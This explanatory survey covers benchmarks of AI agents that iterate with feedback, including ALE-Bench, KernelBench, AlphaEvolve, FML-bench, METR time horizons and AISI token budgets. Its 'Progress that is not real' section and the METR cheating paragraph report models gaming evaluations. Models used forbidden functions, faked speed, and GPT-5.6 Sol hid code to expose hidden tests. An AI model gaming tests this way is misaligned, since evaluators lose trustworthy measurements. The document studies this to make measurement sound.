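*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, June 2025) compares the same models with and without iteration on 40 problems from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, such as finding a short delivery route. Nobody knows the best possible solutions, and human contestants improve their programs for hours or weeks. Each model gave single answers and, in a separate test, refined its program for four hours, receiving the program's score after every attempt. Performance is rated on a scale similar to chess ratings, on which the average human contestant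 gets 1260.

| Model | Single answer | After four hours | Cost per problem, single answer | Cost per problem, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1520 | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1352 | $0.47 | $11.13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1217 | $0.01 | $2.14 |

With refinement, o4-mini-high went from well below the average contestant to the top 22%. A retained share would mean little on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. The share of problems with strong results is more informative. O4-mini-high reached 1600 on none of the problems when it gave a single answer to each, and on 32.5% of them after refinement.

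The "one-shot" setting allowed up to five attempts if a program failed to run, so not every score comes from a single response. Judging by the costs, o4-mini-high probably needed only about 1.1 responses per problem, so its score of 841 is close to a single-response result. The refined score does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the model wrote more than 100 programs per problem and Imajuku and colleagues did not test how well the best of 100 independent programs would have done.

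*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) included such a test. Each of its 250 tasks is to write a kernel that gives the same results as existing code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, but runs faster. Level 1 contains single operations, level 2 short sequences of operations, and level 3 whole neural networks. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a model wrote at least one correct and faster program. All methods except the first used ten model calls.

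| Method | DeepSeek-V3, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | DeepSeek-R1, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6 / 4 / 8 | 12 / 36 / 2 |
| Ten independent attempts | 11 / 14 / 14 | not tested |
| Revision, seeing only the previous program | 9 / 7 / 14 | 18 / 44 / 4 |
| Revision with errors and test results | 13 / 5 / 22 | 41 / 62 / 12 |
| Revision with errors, test results and detailed timings | 19 / 6 / 14 | 43 / 72 / 18 |

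R1's single-attempt score was 28% of its best score with revision on level 1, 50% on level 2 and 11% on level 3. Of the 36 points that revision added on level 2, 8 came from revising without feedback, 18 from adding errors and test results, and 10 from adding timings. Feedback therefore accounted for most of the level 2 gain.

DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, benefited less. On level 2, it succeeded on 14% of tasks with ten independent attempts, but on no more than 7% with any form of revision. With 100 independent attempts, it reached 37% on that level. But on 34 variants of one level 1 operation, it wrote no correct programs in 100 attempts, so more sampling would probably not have helped there.

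*KernelBenchX* (2026) tested kernel writing on 176 tasks and found that revision mainly repairs broken programs. The repaired programs tend to be weaker than those that already worked, because most edits are small local fixes and a fast kernel may need a different design from the start.

The AIDE paper reports one of the largest gains from iteration. On the easier part of MLE-bench, o1-preview earned a medal in 7.6% of attempts alone and 36.4% with AIDE's search, so its medal rate alone was 21% of its rate with the search. The share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, and the share of above-median results from 13.6% to 59.1%, so avoiding invalid files explains only part of the gain. But AIDE could keep working for 24 hours, so the comparison combines the effects of feedback, extra attempts and much more computation.

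None of these gains required a model that chooses its own next step. In ALE-Bench, a program requested one revision after another until the time ran out. On a subset of ten problems, o4-mini-high scored 1411 with this simple cycle and 859 in the OpenHands loop, where the model does choose its next step. Judging by the costs, agents in OpenHands often stopped early. The simple cycle did better largely because the program kept requesting revisions.

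### Building on earlier programs

A stricter test gives both methods the same amount of computation but lets only one build on earlier results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a database of programs and their scores. The system shows a model some of the better programs, asks for changes, scores the new versions and adds them to the database. For the "no evolution" test, the researchers gave the model the same initial program every time, which amounts to many independent attempts.

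They ran this test on two mathematical problems, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. The full system did better on both with the same computing budget. One of its matrix multiplication programs shows why, as it needed 15 successive changes to several parts of the code, including the optimiser and the error function, and a single attempt would have had to make them all at once. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around the central one, beating the previous record of 592. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported practical uses, such as improving a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing.

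*CodeEvolve* (2025) made a similar comparison using an open-source system. It tested a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model on AlphaEvolve's problems with the system's full method, with a simpler form of evolution, and with no evolution. For packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's published result. For 26 circles, simple evolution eventually matched the full method but needed more than twice as many trials. The way a system chooses which earlier programs to show the model therefore affects how much the model gains from them.

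*AdaEvolve* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 172 open-ended computer-science problems in February 2026. A single call averaged 20.6, and more than half of the answers scored zero. Four search methods with 50 calls each averaged between 43.0 and 61.3, so the single call reached 34% to 48% of their scores. The comparison lacks a control with 50 independent calls. *OPT-BENCH* (2026) includes such a control in its scoring, which counts the tasks on which an agent with feedback beats the same agent without any memory of earlier attempts.

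Repeated experiment can also stall when the model stops generating useful new ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared an evolutionary search that used only the model's own knowledge with one that also searched the research literature. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the first version raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 in its first generation and then stopped improving. With literature research, the score reached 0.815 in the fifth generation. Improvements often came in sudden jumps, so a period without improvement doesn't prove that a search has reached its limit.

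Letting an agent choose its actions may help when the task needs investigation. *CVEvolve* (2026), which develops programs for processing scientific data, lets an agent inspect the data, write its own checks and plot results within each round. On held-out data, its best program had an error of 0.12. Two systems with fixed stages, OpenEvolve and ERA, had errors of 0.23 and 0.50 after their progress levelled off. CVEvolve's developers ran this comparison themselves, on one problem, so it is weaker evidence than a test across many tasks.

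### FML-bench

In May 2026, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. The tasks include recognising images with few labelled examples, protecting private training data and making a model forget information. Each task begins with a working method that the agent must improve.

The researchers wanted differences between agents to come only from how each one searches, so all six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same software for running experiments. Each agent had 100 experiments per run. (The paper calls an experiment a "step", but one experiment can involve several model calls.) During the search, agents saw only validation scores. The version with the best validation score was then evaluated once on hidden test data. Each agent ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs.

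The table gives the average improvement on the hidden test as a fraction of each task's scale, which for accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Its last column shows the share of the final improvement that came from the last 50 experiments.

| Agent | Search method | Improvement | First gain, at experiment | Gain from last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a written journal | 0.193 | 16 | 30% |
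| Autoresearch | Keep a change only if it helps | 0.192 | 9 | 19% |
| AIDE | Improve the best program, repair failures | 0.178 | 11 | 12% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution in several separate populations | 0.151 | 15 | 22% |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate ideas, tested one after another | 0.132 | 13 | 11% |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 0.132 | 16 | 32% |

On average, agents first beat the starting method between their 9th and 16th experiment. This suggests that one untested change would often have brought no gain, although a few difficult tasks may raise the average. Between 68% and 89% of the improvement came in the first half of the budget, but most agents found their best version much later, typically after 70 experiments or more.

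The simplest method, Autoresearch, nearly matched the most elaborate one. According to Zou and colleagues, its performance depended on how often small changes help. It ranked first on tasks where they often do, because it accumulates small gains without using experiments to explore new directions. It ranked sixth on tasks where most changes fail, because it discards any change that doesn't help immediately, including the first half of a change that would help only when complete.

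To test this explanation, the researchers built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and opens several branches once the score stops rising. It improved results by 0.208 on average, more than any of the six other agents. However, its lead of 0.015 is small compared with the variation between runs on some tasks. The researchers also ran it on the same tasks that had suggested the idea, so new tasks would be a better test.

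Total token use did not correlate with improvement across the runs. Because every agent had 100 experiments, this shows only that using more tokens per experiment did not reliably lead to better ideas. The study had no control in which GPT-5.4 made 100 independent attempts, so it compares ways of using feedback but does not measure how much feedback helps. All six agents also had to work without their own code editors, which may have held some of them back.

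### Many short runs or one long run

An evaluator with eight hours can let an agent work for the whole time, or start 16 half-hour runs and keep the best result. In one long run, the agent can build on what it has learned, but it may also settle early on an approach that can never work well. Separate runs reduce that risk because the agent starts over each time.

In an invented example, reaching the target score takes three improvements. Each experiment has a 30% chance of finding the next one, but half of all runs begin with a design that can't reach the target at all. The evaluator can afford 40 experiments and can recognise a successful result. A run of n experiments then succeeds with probability

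0.5 × P(at least 3 successes in n trials, each with a chance of 0.3)

A run of ten experiments has a 31% chance of success (0.5 × 0.617). The chance that at least one of four such runs succeeds is about 77% (1 − 0.69^4).

| Use of 40 experiments | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|
| One run of 40 | 50% |
| Two runs of 20 | 73% |
| Four runs of 10 | 77% |
| Eight runs of 5 | 49% |
| Forty single attempts, each needing all three improvements at once | 42% |

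One long run almost always finds the three improvements if its design is sound, but the chance of a sound design limits its success rate to 50%, however many experiments it includes. Runs of five experiments are usually too short to find all three. The best run length is in between, and it depends on how often designs are sound and how many improvements the target requires. A single long run would succeed almost every time if every design were sound, and short runs would be enough if the target required only one improvement.

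METR tested DeepSeek-V3 on RE-Bench by dividing the total time into 30-minute runs and taking the best score, so a one-hour result was the better of two runs. It chose 30 minutes after a small amount of testing. The model tended to repeat the same failing action, so starting again probably helped more than extending a run. With eight hours in total, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. With 16 hours, it only roughly matched o1's one-hour result.

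Taking the best of many runs can also reward luck. METR left the scaling-law experiment out of this evaluation because models often did well on it by picking good numbers by chance. A researcher with 16 answers and no way to score them would not know which to use. METR estimated the experts' 16-hour and 32-hour scores by taking the best of two or four separate eight-hour attempts. This may underestimate people, since an expert with 32 hours could build on the first eight.

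On ALE-Bench, a search with several branches did far better than a narrow one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1264 on the ten-problem subset when its prompt included expert advice, and 1879 when the scaffold also developed many candidates in parallel. The cost rose from $11 to $100 per problem, so part of the gain came from more computation.

Long runs help only if later work can use earlier results. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a team of agents that records its plans, results and failures in shared files. In one 23-hour run, AiScientist carried out 74 cycles of experiments on a program that recognises insults in online comments. The validation score, which is the probability that the program ranks a random insult above a random harmless comment, rose from 0.903 to 0.982 in 18 separate improvements. In the same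 study, AIDE and Codex improved faster at first but then levelled off, while AiScientist kept improving over the 24 hours.

Without the shared files, AiScientist's medal rate on the easier part of MLE-bench fell from 82% to 50%, though most of its submissions were still valid. The files therefore helped mainly with later improvements, not with getting a first version to work. Simply prolonging a run helped much less. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, a basic agent using the open-weight model GLM-5 scored 22.6 at $4.90 per task, while a version designed to keep working scored 22.4 at $54.90.

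### Progress that is not real

Choosing the best of many experiments makes results look better than they are. Suppose an agent tests 100 versions of a program that all have a true accuracy of 80%. On a validation set of 400 examples, chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or around 85%. The agent will report a gain of five points although nothing has improved. Real versions share much of their code and make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows as the agent runs more experiments.

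Hidden test data exposes such false gains. In FML-bench, the average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 for AI Scientist v2 (13% of its average test improvement) to 0.045 for OpenEvolve (30%). CVEvolve's errors were closer together, at 0.11 on its development data and 0.12 on held-out data.

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more serious case with recent models. It tested how well four agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, could improve a smaller model by designing its training data. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Sonnet 5 chose a trained version that had scored 64% during the search. That version scored 52% in the final evaluation, below the untrained model's 61%. The final evaluation used the same questions, so the search score had been partly luck. The drop might have been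 even larger on new questions.

Across four agents and six benchmarks, a later attempt beat the first in 14 of 24 cases. Even the first attempts took several steps, since an agent had already prepared and checked the training data. Gains sometimes came only after many attempts. On competition mathematics, Sonnet 5's first eight valid attempts all scored below 15%, and a later one scored 55%.

The paper also reports that 18 of the 23 searches that continued after their best result ended with a worse one. This is a good reason to save the best version, but it doesn't show that the agents learned nothing from feedback. By definition, no later attempt can beat the best one, so these searches could only end with an equal or worse result, and the other five ended with an equal one.

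An agent can also raise its score without doing the task. METR has seen models use functions that a task forbids, or store results in advance so that a program seems to run faster. It found no such cases in a brief review of some of DeepSeek-V3's runs. Hidden test data doesn't always catch these tricks, because a program that fakes its speed may do so in the final evaluation too. Repeated experiment makes the problem worse, since a search that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep a trick it finds by accident.

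## Time horizons: how success changes with task length

Each RE-Bench problem takes an expert about eight hours, so results on that benchmark can't show whether working in many steps matters more as tasks get longer. METR's time-horizon measurements combine RE-Bench with more than 200 other tasks, which take people from one second to about 30 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first determines how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original study. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that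 takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If a task had no successful timed attempt, the researchers estimated its length.

METR then puts each model in an agent loop and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. (The 2025 study used about eight runs.) Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes the current procedure. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is roughly human performance.

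Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half for any value of β.

Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula to h / (h + t) and gives the following predictions.

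| Time a human needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A two-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be between 7 and 24 minutes based on the maintainers'.

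### Single answers at one end, agent loops at the other

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks: 66 very short questions, the seven RE-Bench problems, and 97 tasks mostly from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks.

| Task | Time a human needs |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
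| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors | 8 hours |

The shortest questions cover single actions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR added them to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fail every task that takes a person more than a minute. In the 2025 study, models answered these questions from a simple prompt rather than in the agent scaffold, so the short end of the curve is in effect made up of bounded answers. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates at about one minute, where the questions end and the agent tasks begin. The jump could come from the change in the kind of task or from the change in how the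 models worked.

Every result for a task longer than a minute comes from a model working in an agent loop. METR did not test bounded answers on the same tasks for comparison, and it did not do so for RE-Bench either.

METR defines long tasks in a way that makes iteration seem essential. A task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or parallel model calls could each take one. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

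A model may need only a few steps for work that takes a person many. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. A programmer might spend most of an hour running and correcting a data-conversion script, while a strong model might write a working version on its first try. The fact that a task takes people a long time is therefore weak evidence that a model needs many steps to do it.

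There seems to be no published time horizon for models that can reason at length but can't use tools. Evaluators could measure one on the METR tasks whose files fit into a prompt. A strong model would probably still solve the data-conversion task with a bounded answer if it could see the examples. It would have more trouble with the trading tool, because it could not time its code to check whether the code was 30 times faster. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon without a chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour. That estimate can't substitute for the missing measurement, because the tasks differ and the model lacked both written reasoning and tools.

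### From minutes to a working week

METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and the first four rows of the table come from that release. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
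|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If a model solved three of the five longest tasks instead of two, its success rate on them would rise from 40% to 60%. With a β of 1, the horizon implied by those tasks would then rise from two-thirds of their length to one and a half times their length.

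Replacing tasks can also change a model's estimated horizon. Between the two versions of the suite, the estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities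 are also getting harder to measure.

Some of the new tasks have no automatic check. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can learn less from its own attempts at such work, because it can't run a test to find out whether an evaluation will be useful.

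Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. They scored each task by how many of 16 messy features it had. Among tasks of the same length, success was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point. The tasks averaged only 3.2 points, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A horizon measured on tidy tasks with reliable tests may therefore overstate what an agent working in a loop can do on messier ones.

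Cheating can inflate horizons too. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct loop. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR could not produce a robust horizon estimate for the model because the result depended too heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating.

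### Errors and repairs over many steps

Loops should matter more on longer tasks because small error rates compound over many dependent steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step and no repairs has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100). If feedback lets it catch and repair 80% of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step and its chance of success rises to about 82% (0.998^100).

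The middle column of the table assumes that a model repairs half of its errors by checking its own reasoning, without outside feedback.

| Dependent steps | No repair | Half of errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |

If the middle column represents a bounded answer and the last an agent loop, the retained share is 97% at 10 steps, 74% at 100 and 41% at 300. The same model with the same feedback appears to depend very little on the loop for short tasks but heavily for long ones. More generally, repairing a share c of all errors makes the longest feasible task about 1/(1 − c) times as long, so repairing 80% of errors makes it about five times as long.

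But errors can also compound in a loop, and a repair can damage something that worked, as happened with four of the PHITS files. Even a low rate of damage can cancel the benefit of checking. If a model makes errors in 1% of its steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without checking. If checking repairs 80% of those errors but breaks 1% of the correct steps, the error rate rises to about 1.2% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps falls to 30%. In this example, checking helps only if it breaks fewer than about 0.8% of the correct steps.

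Newer models seem to handle their mistakes better. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from late 2023 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed in 12 runs because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up too early or submitted without checking in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets of failures are hard to compare because o1 failed on more difficult tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

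How well a model recovers from errors may depend on its scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One was a simple ReAct loop. The other two had a separate planning stage, and one of these also used a model call to review progress. On the harder questions, the two planning scaffolds made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered more often from errors partway through.

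Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on these questions differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a software fault, while GPT-5.5's differed by only six points. The scaffolds also had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap. METR found no significant difference in its own comparison of scaffolds on software tasks.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

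In the 100-step example, the risk of failure is the same at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fits METR's data well. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then falls in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

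p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

With METR's horizons, this formula implies that the first GPT-4 had an 18% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and Claude Opus 4.5 about a 0.2% chance. Ord's model also predicts that an agent will succeed on a quarter of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and on one in 16 of those four times as long.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which adds a second parameter, κ:

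p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant, and when κ is lower, the rate falls as a task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what AI agents cost, gives Hamilton's values of κ as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction, and writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks beyond their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

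The table shows how far apart the three curves are when β is 1 for METR's curve and κ is at the lower end of Hamilton's range.

| Task length as a multiple of the horizon | METR's curve | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 1/10 | 91% | 93% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | 11% | 0.4% | 9% |

All three curves agree at the horizon, where METR's estimates are most informative. They differ most at high success rates. With a constant failure rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have at least a 99% chance of success on tasks that take a person up to 14 minutes. That limit falls to 10 minutes on METR's curve and 50 seconds on the curve with a κ of 0.6. Hamilton argues that METR's curve makes models look almost perfect on easy tasks, where real systems still make occasional random errors. METR doesn't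 report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the time horizon METR had first estimated for the model. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of GPT-5's failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks it can't do, rather than from random errors that could happen at any point in a task.

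Differences between tasks can also make the failure rate appear to fall. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall horizon is then about an hour and a half. It succeeds on 30% of six-hour tasks, although a single constant rate would predict 6%, and on 84% of 15-minute tasks instead of 89%. Hamilton found this same pattern, but in this example the agent's failure rate never falls as it works. The values of κ therefore don't prove that agents make fewer errors later in a task.

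The same uncertainty affects the objection about compounding errors. If errors usually made further errors more likely, the failure rate would rise during a task and κ would be above 1. Hamilton's values are below 1, so compounding doesn't dominate METR's results as a whole. It could still be common within individual runs, because the mixture of easy and hard tasks would hide it.

A curve of success against task length by itself also can't separate the value of the loop from the skill of the model. A model that makes errors in 0.2% of its steps and repairs none has the same success rate at every length as a model that makes errors in 1% of its steps and repairs 80% of them. Without the loop, neither could repair errors, which wouldn't affect the first model but would make the second fail most of its long tasks.

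### More tokens for longer tasks

Long tasks also need a large enough token budget. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Code barely changed with four times as many tokens, so something other than the budget limited the model's performance on those tasks.

AISI has found a stronger effect in cybersecurity. On private tasks, it measured how many attempts succeeded within a given number of tokens. Success kept rising at high budgets for newer models, while older ones gained less. Because AISI plots budgets on a logarithmic scale, a steady rise means each further gain requires multiplying the number of tokens. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it varied the number of turns instead of tokens.

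The token limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days when it allowed 50 million. A low limit holds back the newest models most, because they can make better use of long runs.

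If a token budget counts the history a model rereads at each step, a budget twenty times larger allows fewer than twenty times as many steps. When each step adds 1,000 tokens, 2.5 million tokens allow about 70 steps and 50 million allow about 315. Software that stores or shortens the history can fit more steps into the same budget.

AISI also compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. This minimum tends to rise with task length. AISI concludes that long tasks use many tokens partly because they require a certain amount of work, and not only because agents are wasteful. The relationship varies a lot from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering. The minimum may also fall as models improve. On a narrower set of cybersecurity tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, AISI found that Mythos Preview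 and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens.

We can't infer from these minimums how many tokens a bounded answer would need, because an agent's total includes tool output and reread history. A rising success curve also doesn't prove that long runs are better than repeated short ones, because a count of attempts that have succeeded so far can only rise as the token budget grows. AISI could make a fair comparison by testing one run of 50 million tokens against 20 separate runs of 2.5 million each, counting a task as solved if any of the 20 succeeded. The shorter runs would probably fail on tasks that no agent has solved with fewer than 2.5 million tokens.
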